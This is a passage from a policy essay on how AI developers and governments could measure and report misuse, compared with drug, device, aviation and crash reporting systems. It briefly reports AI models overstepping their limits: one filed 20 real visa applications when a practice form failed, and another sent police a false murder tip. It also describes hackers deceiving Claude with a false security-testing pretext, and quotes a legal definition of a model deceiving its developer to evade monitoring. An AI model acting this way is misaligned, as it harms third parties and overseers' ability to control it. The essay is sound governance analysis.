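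The estimate usually comes from sales. If a company sells 73 million tablets and patients take one a day, they have used the drug for about 200,000 patient-years. Forty reports of liver damage would then be 20 per 100,000 patient-years. The true rate is almost certainly higher because of under-reporting, but the regulator can at least see whether reports are growing faster than sales. An AI developer has its own usage figures, so it wouldn't need to estimate use from sales.

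The other remedy is to search medical records directly instead of waiting for reports. In 2007, Congress told the FDA to build a system for this, which became Sentinel. Insurers and health systems keep the records of more than 100 million people on their own computers, in a common format, so that the FDA can write one program and send it to all of them. Each organisation runs the program and returns the results, mostly as counts, which the FDA adds up without needing to collect everyone's medical records in one place.

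Sentinel's pilot version soon helped the FDA correct a misleading impression created by spontaneous reports. After the FDA approved the blood thinner dabigatran in 2010, it received far more reports of serious bleeding for dabigatran than for warfarin, the older drug that dabigatran was meant to replace. Doctors already knew that warfarin caused bleeding, so few reported it. The FDA used the pilot to count hospital-treated bleeding among new users of each drug, and in 2012 it announced that the rate was no higher with dabigatran.

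That comparison did little to adjust for differences between the patients who got each drug. In 2014, the FDA published a larger study of Medicare patients that adjusted for more of these differences. It found fewer strokes and less bleeding in the brain with dabigatran, but more bleeding in the stomach and intestines. Having a denominator got the FDA much closer to the truth, but it also needed to compare similar groups of patients.

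### The hidden device reports

The FDA's record on medical devices shows the risk of confidential reporting. Doctors and researchers used MAUDE, the agency's public device database, to look for problems with a product. In March 2019, Kaiser Health News revealed that the FDA had allowed some manufacturers to send summaries to a separate internal database instead of MAUDE. About 1.1 million reports had gone there since 2016. A former FDA commissioner said he hadn't known about the programme.

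For 2016, the public database, MAUDE, contained 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while the hidden database contained nearly 10,000. A surgeon who checked MAUDE before choosing a stapler would have seen less than 1% of the reports and had no reason to suspect there were more. The FDA ended the programme and released the old reports later in 2019.

The FDA understandably wanted the programme to save its reviewers from reading thousands of near-identical reports about problems they already knew of. Developers leave ordinary scams out of their threat reports for much the same reason. But a surgeon may not know about a problem that is familiar to the FDA's reviewers, and outsiders often most need to know how many ordinary cases there are. If legislators let developers report some misuse confidentially, they should at least require the regulator to publish how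 many confidential reports it receives and which products they concern.

### A Sentinel-type query for AI developers

No AI developer takes part in anything like Sentinel, but the design would suit them because their logs are too sensitive to pool. Suppose an independent body wants to know how common refund fraud is. It could proceed as follows:

1. It writes a definition, such as any account that generates at least 50 messages in a month asking different people for bank details to pay a refund.
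2. Each developer searches its stored conversations for accounts that match.
3. Honest shops will match too, so each developer's staff read a random sample of the matches and record how many are fraud.
4. Each developer returns only totals, and merges any that fall below a minimum group size.

With three invented developers, the answers might look like this:

| Developer | Accounts | Accounts it can search | Matches | Share of sample confirmed as fraud | Estimated frauds per million searchable accounts |
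|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 million | 40 million | 2,000 | 60% | 30 |
| B | 12 million | 10 million | 900 | 80% | 72 |
| C | 30 million | 5 million | 100 | 30% | 6 |

Together, the three companies would have about 1,950 fraudulent accounts among the 55 million they could search, or 35 per million. No existing source gives a figure like this. An auditor could reread some of the samples under a confidentiality agreement to check that the companies define fraud the same way.

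Developer C looks by far the safest, but it could search only a sixth of its accounts. The other 25 million might have zero data retention, and fraudsters might prefer them for that reason. Although the table doesn't show how much fraud those accounts contain, it does show that nobody has searched them, which a threat report from C might not mention.

Customers could fill part of this gap. In Sentinel, the data stay with whoever already holds them, and under Anthropic's new safeguards the customer often holds them. A bank that keeps its own Claude logs could run the search itself and return a count. Its contract with Anthropic would have to allow this, and the bank would need some assurance that nobody would single it out.

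Past AI misuse would be harder to study than past use of a medicine. Insurers keep their records for years, so the FDA can ask about a drug that patients took in 2019. A developer that deletes conversations after 30 days can't answer a question about last spring, so it would have to run the same search every month and save the totals. Those totals would also count accounts rather than individual offenders.

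### Where the comparison with medicines fails

Unlike drugs, offenders can adapt when regulators start watching them. If the independent body published its definition of refund fraud, the ring could send 49 messages from each account to stay below the threshold. The body could keep the exact threshold secret or change it regularly, but changing it makes it hard to compare one year with the next. It could use both the old and new definitions for a while to see how much of any change in the figures comes from the new wording.

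Drug regulators handle some reports that involve crime, such as the making of counterfeit medicines. The MHRA may pass Yellow Card reports about suspected fakes to the police. Almost every report to an AI misuse system would raise the question of whether to tell the police, and people would be less willing to submit reports if they expected the police to receive them.

Victims of AI misuse are also less able than patients to report harm. A patient usually knows which pill he took, but the nurse did not know that AI was involved. Pesticides are a closer comparison, because they can harm people who never bought or used them. Wei and Heim describe the resulting system in the United States, where farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories, hospitals and several government agencies all report or share data on pesticide harm. Banks and telephone companies could do the same for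 scams. However, unlike a laboratory testing blood for a pesticide, a bank has no reliable test for whether an AI wrote a message.

Developers are also reluctant to look for misuse, just as drug companies have an interest in not finding side effects. The American rule only partly solves this problem for drugs. It requires companies to review any information they receive, but the 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the information arrives, so a company that receives little information has little to report. Drug companies get much of their information from doctors and patients they don't control, whereas AI developers learn about misuse largely from their own monitoring, which they can cut back. If legislators required developers to report only the misuse they knew about, the most careful companies would have the most to report and would look the worst. A compulsory query is fairer because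 every developer has to run the same search.

The least developed part of any such system would be its vocabulary. Drug regulators can add up reports from Japan and Brazil because they code them with the same medical dictionary, MedDRA. Panajotovikj and Mestres found 24,537 of its terms in the four databases they compared, and only 4% of those terms appeared in just one database. Reaching this level of shared coding took decades of cooperation, starting with the WHO's international programme in 1968. Dixon and Frase found in 2024 that the two main public databases of AI incidents classified harm in conflicting ways. If one developer files the furniture-shop ring under fraud, another under impersonation and a third under spam, a regulator that counts fraud will miss two of the three reports. A dozen agreed broad categories would be enough to begin with, though MedDRA's thousands of terms suggest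 that the list would soon grow.

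## How AI reporting rules compare with these systems

Drug companies have had to report harm for decades, but laws requiring AI developers to report incidents are new and leave out nearly all misuse. Legislators wrote them mainly with disasters and models escaping human control in mind. Developers also warn each other about some threats. In late 2026, the White House began demanding incident reports without a new law.

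### The laws in California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train the most powerful models, meaning those that take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and it makes them report any "critical safety incident". Sidhu and colleagues quote the definition, which covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
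- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this don't count.

Misuse qualifies for reporting mainly as a catastrophic risk, for which the law sets a very high threshold. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.

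A developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state's public-records law doesn't apply to these reports. From January 2027 the Office must publish a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information.

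The first summary may well contain few incidents or none. Readers could easily take a low number as a sign that misuse is rare, when it would mostly reflect the definition of an incident. If there are only one or two incidents, the Office will also struggle to describe them without identifying the companies involved, because so few companies train models of this size.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect in January 2027. It will give large developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents to a new office inside the state's financial regulator. Sidhu and colleagues note that the final version adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident.

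That change removed one way that misuse might have become reportable. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 listed "unauthorized use of a frontier model" as a reportable event if it gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Under that version, a developer might have had to report a dangerous user before anyone was hurt.

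The EU's AI Act covers more misuse, because its definition of a "serious incident" has no such threshold. One death is enough, as is serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The definition includes harm that the AI system led to "directly or indirectly", and it doesn't require a malfunction.

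The Act has two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. They must report within two days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted, ten days if someone dies, and 15 days otherwise. But EU negotiators agreed in 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for most systems, so Article 73 will have little effect until then.

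Article 55 matters more for chatbots. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Most large Western developers, but not Meta, have signed a voluntary Code of Practice that replaces the vague deadline with fixed ones of two to 15 days, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Signatories also agree to look for incidents in police reports, news stories and social media, which should help them find harm that their own logs can't show.

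Article 78 bars officials from disclosing trade secrets and other confidential information, and it also protects criminal investigations and national security. The Act doesn't require anyone to publish the incident reports.

| | California and New York | EU AI Act | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover misuse? | Almost only if it causes a catastrophe | Yes, if it leads to serious harm | Yes, for some grave threats |
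| Who reports? | Developers of the most powerful models | The same, plus providers of high-risk systems from late 2027 | Member companies, by agreement |
| How fast? | California: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk; New York: 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No public deadline |
| Who may read the reports? | A state office, which may pass them to other authorities | The AI Office and national authorities | Other members |
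| What does the public get? | Yearly summaries | No regular publication of incidents | No regular publication of cases |
| What protects the reporter? | In California, an exemption from public-records law | Officials' duty of confidentiality | Confidentiality between members |

### Two serious cases that nobody had to report

The November 2025 espionage campaign came before SB 53 took effect, but the law would not have required a report even if it had been in force. The hackers never accessed Claude's weights. Claude followed its operators' directions, so Anthropic hadn't lost control of it in the sense the law seems to intend. The law covers a model that deceives its developer, but here the hackers deceived Claude by telling it that they were doing legitimate security testing. The handful of confirmed break-ins came nowhere near causing 50 casualties or, as far as anyone knows, $1 billion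 in damage.

The answer in Europe is less clear. Spies usually try not to disrupt the systems they break into, so the campaign might not meet the Act's definition. A company that had signed the Code of Practice might still decide the campaign was a serious cybersecurity breach and report it within five days.

In the second case, a user of the life-science platform wanted help with a grant application on making chikungunya more transmissible. Expert help with a biological weapon is one of the dangers SB 53 describes, but the law requires a report only once harm has resulted, and the EU's definition also depends on actual harm. Nobody is known to have been hurt, so Anthropic could have banned the accounts without telling any of these authorities.

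If cases this serious fall outside the rules, ordinary fraud will too. The FBI's total for all AI-related losses in 2025, $893 million, would fall below California's threshold for a single catastrophic incident. The Tumbler Ridge shooting, which killed eight people, would also fall far below the state's casualty threshold.

The narrow definitions in the California and EU rules exclude small harms and also large dangers that haven't yet caused any harm. There is a decent argument for excluding small harms, since an office that receives 20,000 scam reports may miss the one about a virus, but it doesn't justify excluding large dangers. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near-misses, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

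A near-miss is harder to define for misuse than for accidents. Every refused request could count as one, and Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. A workable rule might cover only cases where a user got past the safeguards and received substantial help with something that could kill many people. The developer could check both conditions in its own logs without knowing what the user did next.

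### Warnings between developers

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Members can tell each other about flaws in their models, threats such as misuse, and dangerous new abilities. The agreement focuses on serious risks, including biological weapons and advanced hacking.

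The biology platform shows why this is useful. The competitor that received the most sensitive requests may not have understood their significance. A private warning could have helped it find the accounts within hours. But the agreement doesn't help if the competitor isn't a member, or if people run downloaded models on their own machines.

Members also tend to share information when doing so serves their own interests. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to exchange information about distillation by Chinese competitors, which harms the members themselves.

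### The White House's demand for reports

The US federal government began demanding reports because AI models had done things no one asked them to do. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic told a model to fill out a practice copy of a government form. The practice version didn't load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. It filed 20 visa applications this way, but the department processed none of them. In July, another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic noticed only in late September and told the police in early October.

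On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force that President Trump had just set up, responded with a statement aimed at every AI company. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," it said, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The task force didn't explain in the statement what would happen to a company that failed to report. It mentioned a memorandum developers had signed in September, but Duball describes that accord as self-regulatory in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

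The task force told companies to disclose "incidents involving their models". Read literally, that includes every scam message a chatbot has written, though the officials were clearly thinking of models acting outside their developers' control. When a model misbehaves in a company's own test, no customer's confidentiality is at stake. But a misuse report concerns a user, and the Stored Communications Act, where it applies, limits what a provider may voluntarily disclose to the government. The task force's press statement can't override that law, so a developer that followed the demand literally and handed over a fraudster's name might break it.

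The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October. It put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a system to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, as Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. A jailbreak is a trick that gets around a model's safeguards, so this system could cover some misuse. The task force didn't discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting. It has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle its approach.

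The detailed guidance that followed the next day deliberately excludes misuse. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced AI agents, two of which are notifying the government and sharing information publicly. It uses the term "control incident" for serious cases in which an agent breaks its operator's limits without anyone telling it to, so actions directed by the operator or an attacker don't count. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

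By this definition, the visa applications were a control incident and the espionage campaign wasn't. The distinction is sensible, because an engineer trying to keep a model under control needs different evidence from an investigator trying to stop a criminal. But the government now has a careful vocabulary for the first problem and nothing comparable for the second, though NIST has started work on it. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report, based on a meeting of more than 400 people in May, that also considers harm from misuse. It lists information sharing as future work.

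*Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that in October the administration embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. At a White House meeting on 12 November, task force officials recommended nearly the opposite, advising federal agencies to limit AI companies' liability for the next 12 months or longer so that the companies would report serious security incidents. The Chinese financial news site 金融界, in *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), attributes this to an official who spoke anonymously because the meeting was private. The official said that the old standards for taking action might be out of date and could discourage companies from sharing important information.

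The advice addresses a problem, since few companies will volunteer a report that may get them fined. But it came from an unnamed official describing a private meeting, and a company's lawyers would want to see it in writing. It also concerns only federal regulators. The families suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge and the state attorneys general who subpoenaed the company in June could still use a report as evidence if they obtained it.

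Participants in the same meeting did discuss misuse, including how to get critical sectors to report attacks carried out with AI, according to Constantin's *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (2026). EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) names banking, energy and emergency services. Organizations in these sectors would be reporting as victims, so they would often need an AI developer's help to find out whether AI was involved.

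In December the six companies behind the September accord agreed on their first deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists five commitments, including hiring an external auditor by 31 December and setting minimum internal standards for safety controls by the end of January. None of them covers incident reports. An external auditor could still check whether a developer's published misuse cases are representative, if the auditor's contract allowed it.

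Apart from the duty to report child sexual abuse material, no federal statute requires a developer to report misuse of its models. Senator Ed Markey proposed a bill in September 2026 that would create a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at companies such as OpenAI (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). Such a board could catch uncorrected errors in AI companies' explanations, as the Cyber Safety Review Board did with Microsoft's. But it would investigate only a few large attacks in depth, so the public would still need another source for the number of ordinary ones.

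### Confidential reports to a government body

Aviation provides the best argument for confidential reporting. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for passing the warning to other airlines.

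The American aviation regulator, the FAA, soon started a reporting programme, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 NASA has collected the reports instead, removing the names and publishing many of the reports in a searchable database. The FAA promises not to use the reports against the people who file them, and it waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Neither promise covers accidents or crimes.

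The exception for crimes may not be a serious obstacle, even though nearly every misuse report would describe a crime. In aviation, the person who reports is often the person who broke the rule, whereas the developer that reports the furniture-shop ring didn't commit the fraud. A law could therefore protect the developer and leave the ring open to prosecution. It could also protect only the report, as CIRCIA does, so that a developer couldn't hide evidence of its own negligence by reporting it.

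Hoefer explains that some protection is necessary because a candid report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is the evidence a plaintiff's lawyer would want. He cites recommendations from GovAI, an AI governance think tank, to extend reporting to near-misses and to encourage companies to report early and candidly. These two proposals depend on each other, because a near-miss causes no deaths that would prompt outside questions, so a company can usually keep it to itself.

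The main objection to confidential reporting to a government body is that the public may learn nothing. The FDA's hidden device reports were also confidential, and surgeons were worse off for not knowing about them. NASA's system avoids this problem by publishing cases with the names removed. An AI misuse scheme that published only yearly totals would tell the public much less, though it would still be an improvement.

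A confidential reporting scheme could ease all four sets of obligations, but only if a legislature designed it to. Contracts are the simplest, because confidentiality clauses usually make an exception for disclosures the law requires. Officials with security clearances could receive classified details, and could keep a record of a case while withholding it during a police investigation. Privacy law is harder, because Congress would need to add an exception to the Stored Communications Act, as it did for reports to NCMEC, or accept reports that contain no user data.

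Lawmakers would also have to be careful about ordering developers to search for crime. American courts might treat a company that searches on the government's orders as a government agent, and exclude what it found from a trial. Requiring developers to report totals carries much less of this risk.

### Public registers

Anyone can look up and count the cases in a public register. The closest working example is run by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Since 2021 it has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver-assistance systems, and it publishes the reports with each company's name. Journalists and researchers have used these reports to find patterns that the companies hadn't announced.

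Confidentiality has weakened even this register. Tesla has had the descriptions of its crashes redacted as confidential business information, so readers can see that a crash happened but often not how. NHTSA also warns against using the numbers to compare companies, because some cars send crash data to their maker automatically, and a maker that learns of more crashes reports more of them. AI developers that are good at detecting misuse would likewise report more of it and unfairly look worse than those that detect less.

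Unlike a crash register, a register of misuse could also help criminals who read it. Its entries would therefore have to be short, leaving out most of the detail that makes a case report useful.

A register does little to loosen the restrictions from privacy law and classification, and must comply with both. If a statute made publication compulsory, a register could loosen the confidentiality terms in customer contracts, because a deployer could no longer require the existence of a case to be kept secret. It could also limit how much open investigations keep from the public. An entry could read "withheld until 1 March at the request of a court", so readers would at least know that information was being withheld.

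### Access for vetted researchers

A small group of outsiders could see much more than the public can safely see. The EU already requires the largest online platforms and search engines to give researchers this kind of access. Under Article 40 of its Digital Services Act, researchers can apply to a national regulator for a platform's internal data. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, show that they can protect the data, and publish their results free of charge. Researchers have been able to apply since October 2025. The law covers services by type and size, so a company isn't covered merely because it develops AI.

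Researchers could draw a random sample of a developer's misuse investigations and check how the published cases differ from the rest. This would be the most direct way to measure selection bias.

Researchers usually have to trust the company to give them all the data, which is a weakness. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a dataset it had given academics for studies of social media and elections was missing about half of its American users. The academics had worked with the dataset for well over a year, and one of them found the problem by comparing it with a report Facebook had published. An AI developer could make a similar honest mistake, for instance by forgetting to mention that a third of its traffic has zero data retention.

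Limiting access to vetted researchers could make European privacy law much less of an obstacle, particularly if the researchers receive records they can't link to anyone. American law is more restrictive, so developers would need users' consent or a change in the law to share records. Alternatively, they could run the researchers' queries themselves and return only counts, as in Sentinel. Contracts would need a clause permitting access. Researchers still couldn't see most classified cases and open investigations, but they could be told how many cases had been removed from their sample.

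Access can also mean permission to test a model. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised testers check whether AI systems can produce child sexual abuse images, testing that would otherwise be a crime. A similar exemption in the United States would let the university team from the earlier example run its experiment under supervision instead of guessing from the model's other abilities.

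### Voluntary publication

Voluntary publication needs no new law, and it has produced almost all the detailed public evidence on AI misuse. SB 53 didn't require Anthropic to describe the biology platform, and no regulator asked OpenAI to explain how a Cambodian scam compound fined its workers. Companies can also revise their reporting within months. Anthropic added technical traces to its reports less than a year after critics complained, while CISA has spent more than four years on the CIRCIA rule.

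Voluntary reporting lets companies decide what to leave out. It also penalizes the first company to be thorough. If one developer published 4,000 confirmed misuse cases and its closest competitor published 12, newspapers would write about the 4,000, worried customers would ask questions, and the competitor would conclude that it had published enough.

Developers could avoid much of this by publishing the same figures on the same day. The Frontier Model Forum, which already brings the main American companies together, could adapt the incident report template that Sidhu and colleagues have proposed. The template would need only a few entries for misuse, such as the numbers of accounts investigated, cases confirmed and cases published, and the share of traffic that nobody could search.

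Voluntary publication can't loosen a legal prohibition, so classified material and sealed court orders would stay secret. But it could change customer contracts faster than any statute. By adding one sentence to its standard terms, a developer could gain permission to include every business customer's traffic in anonymous totals.
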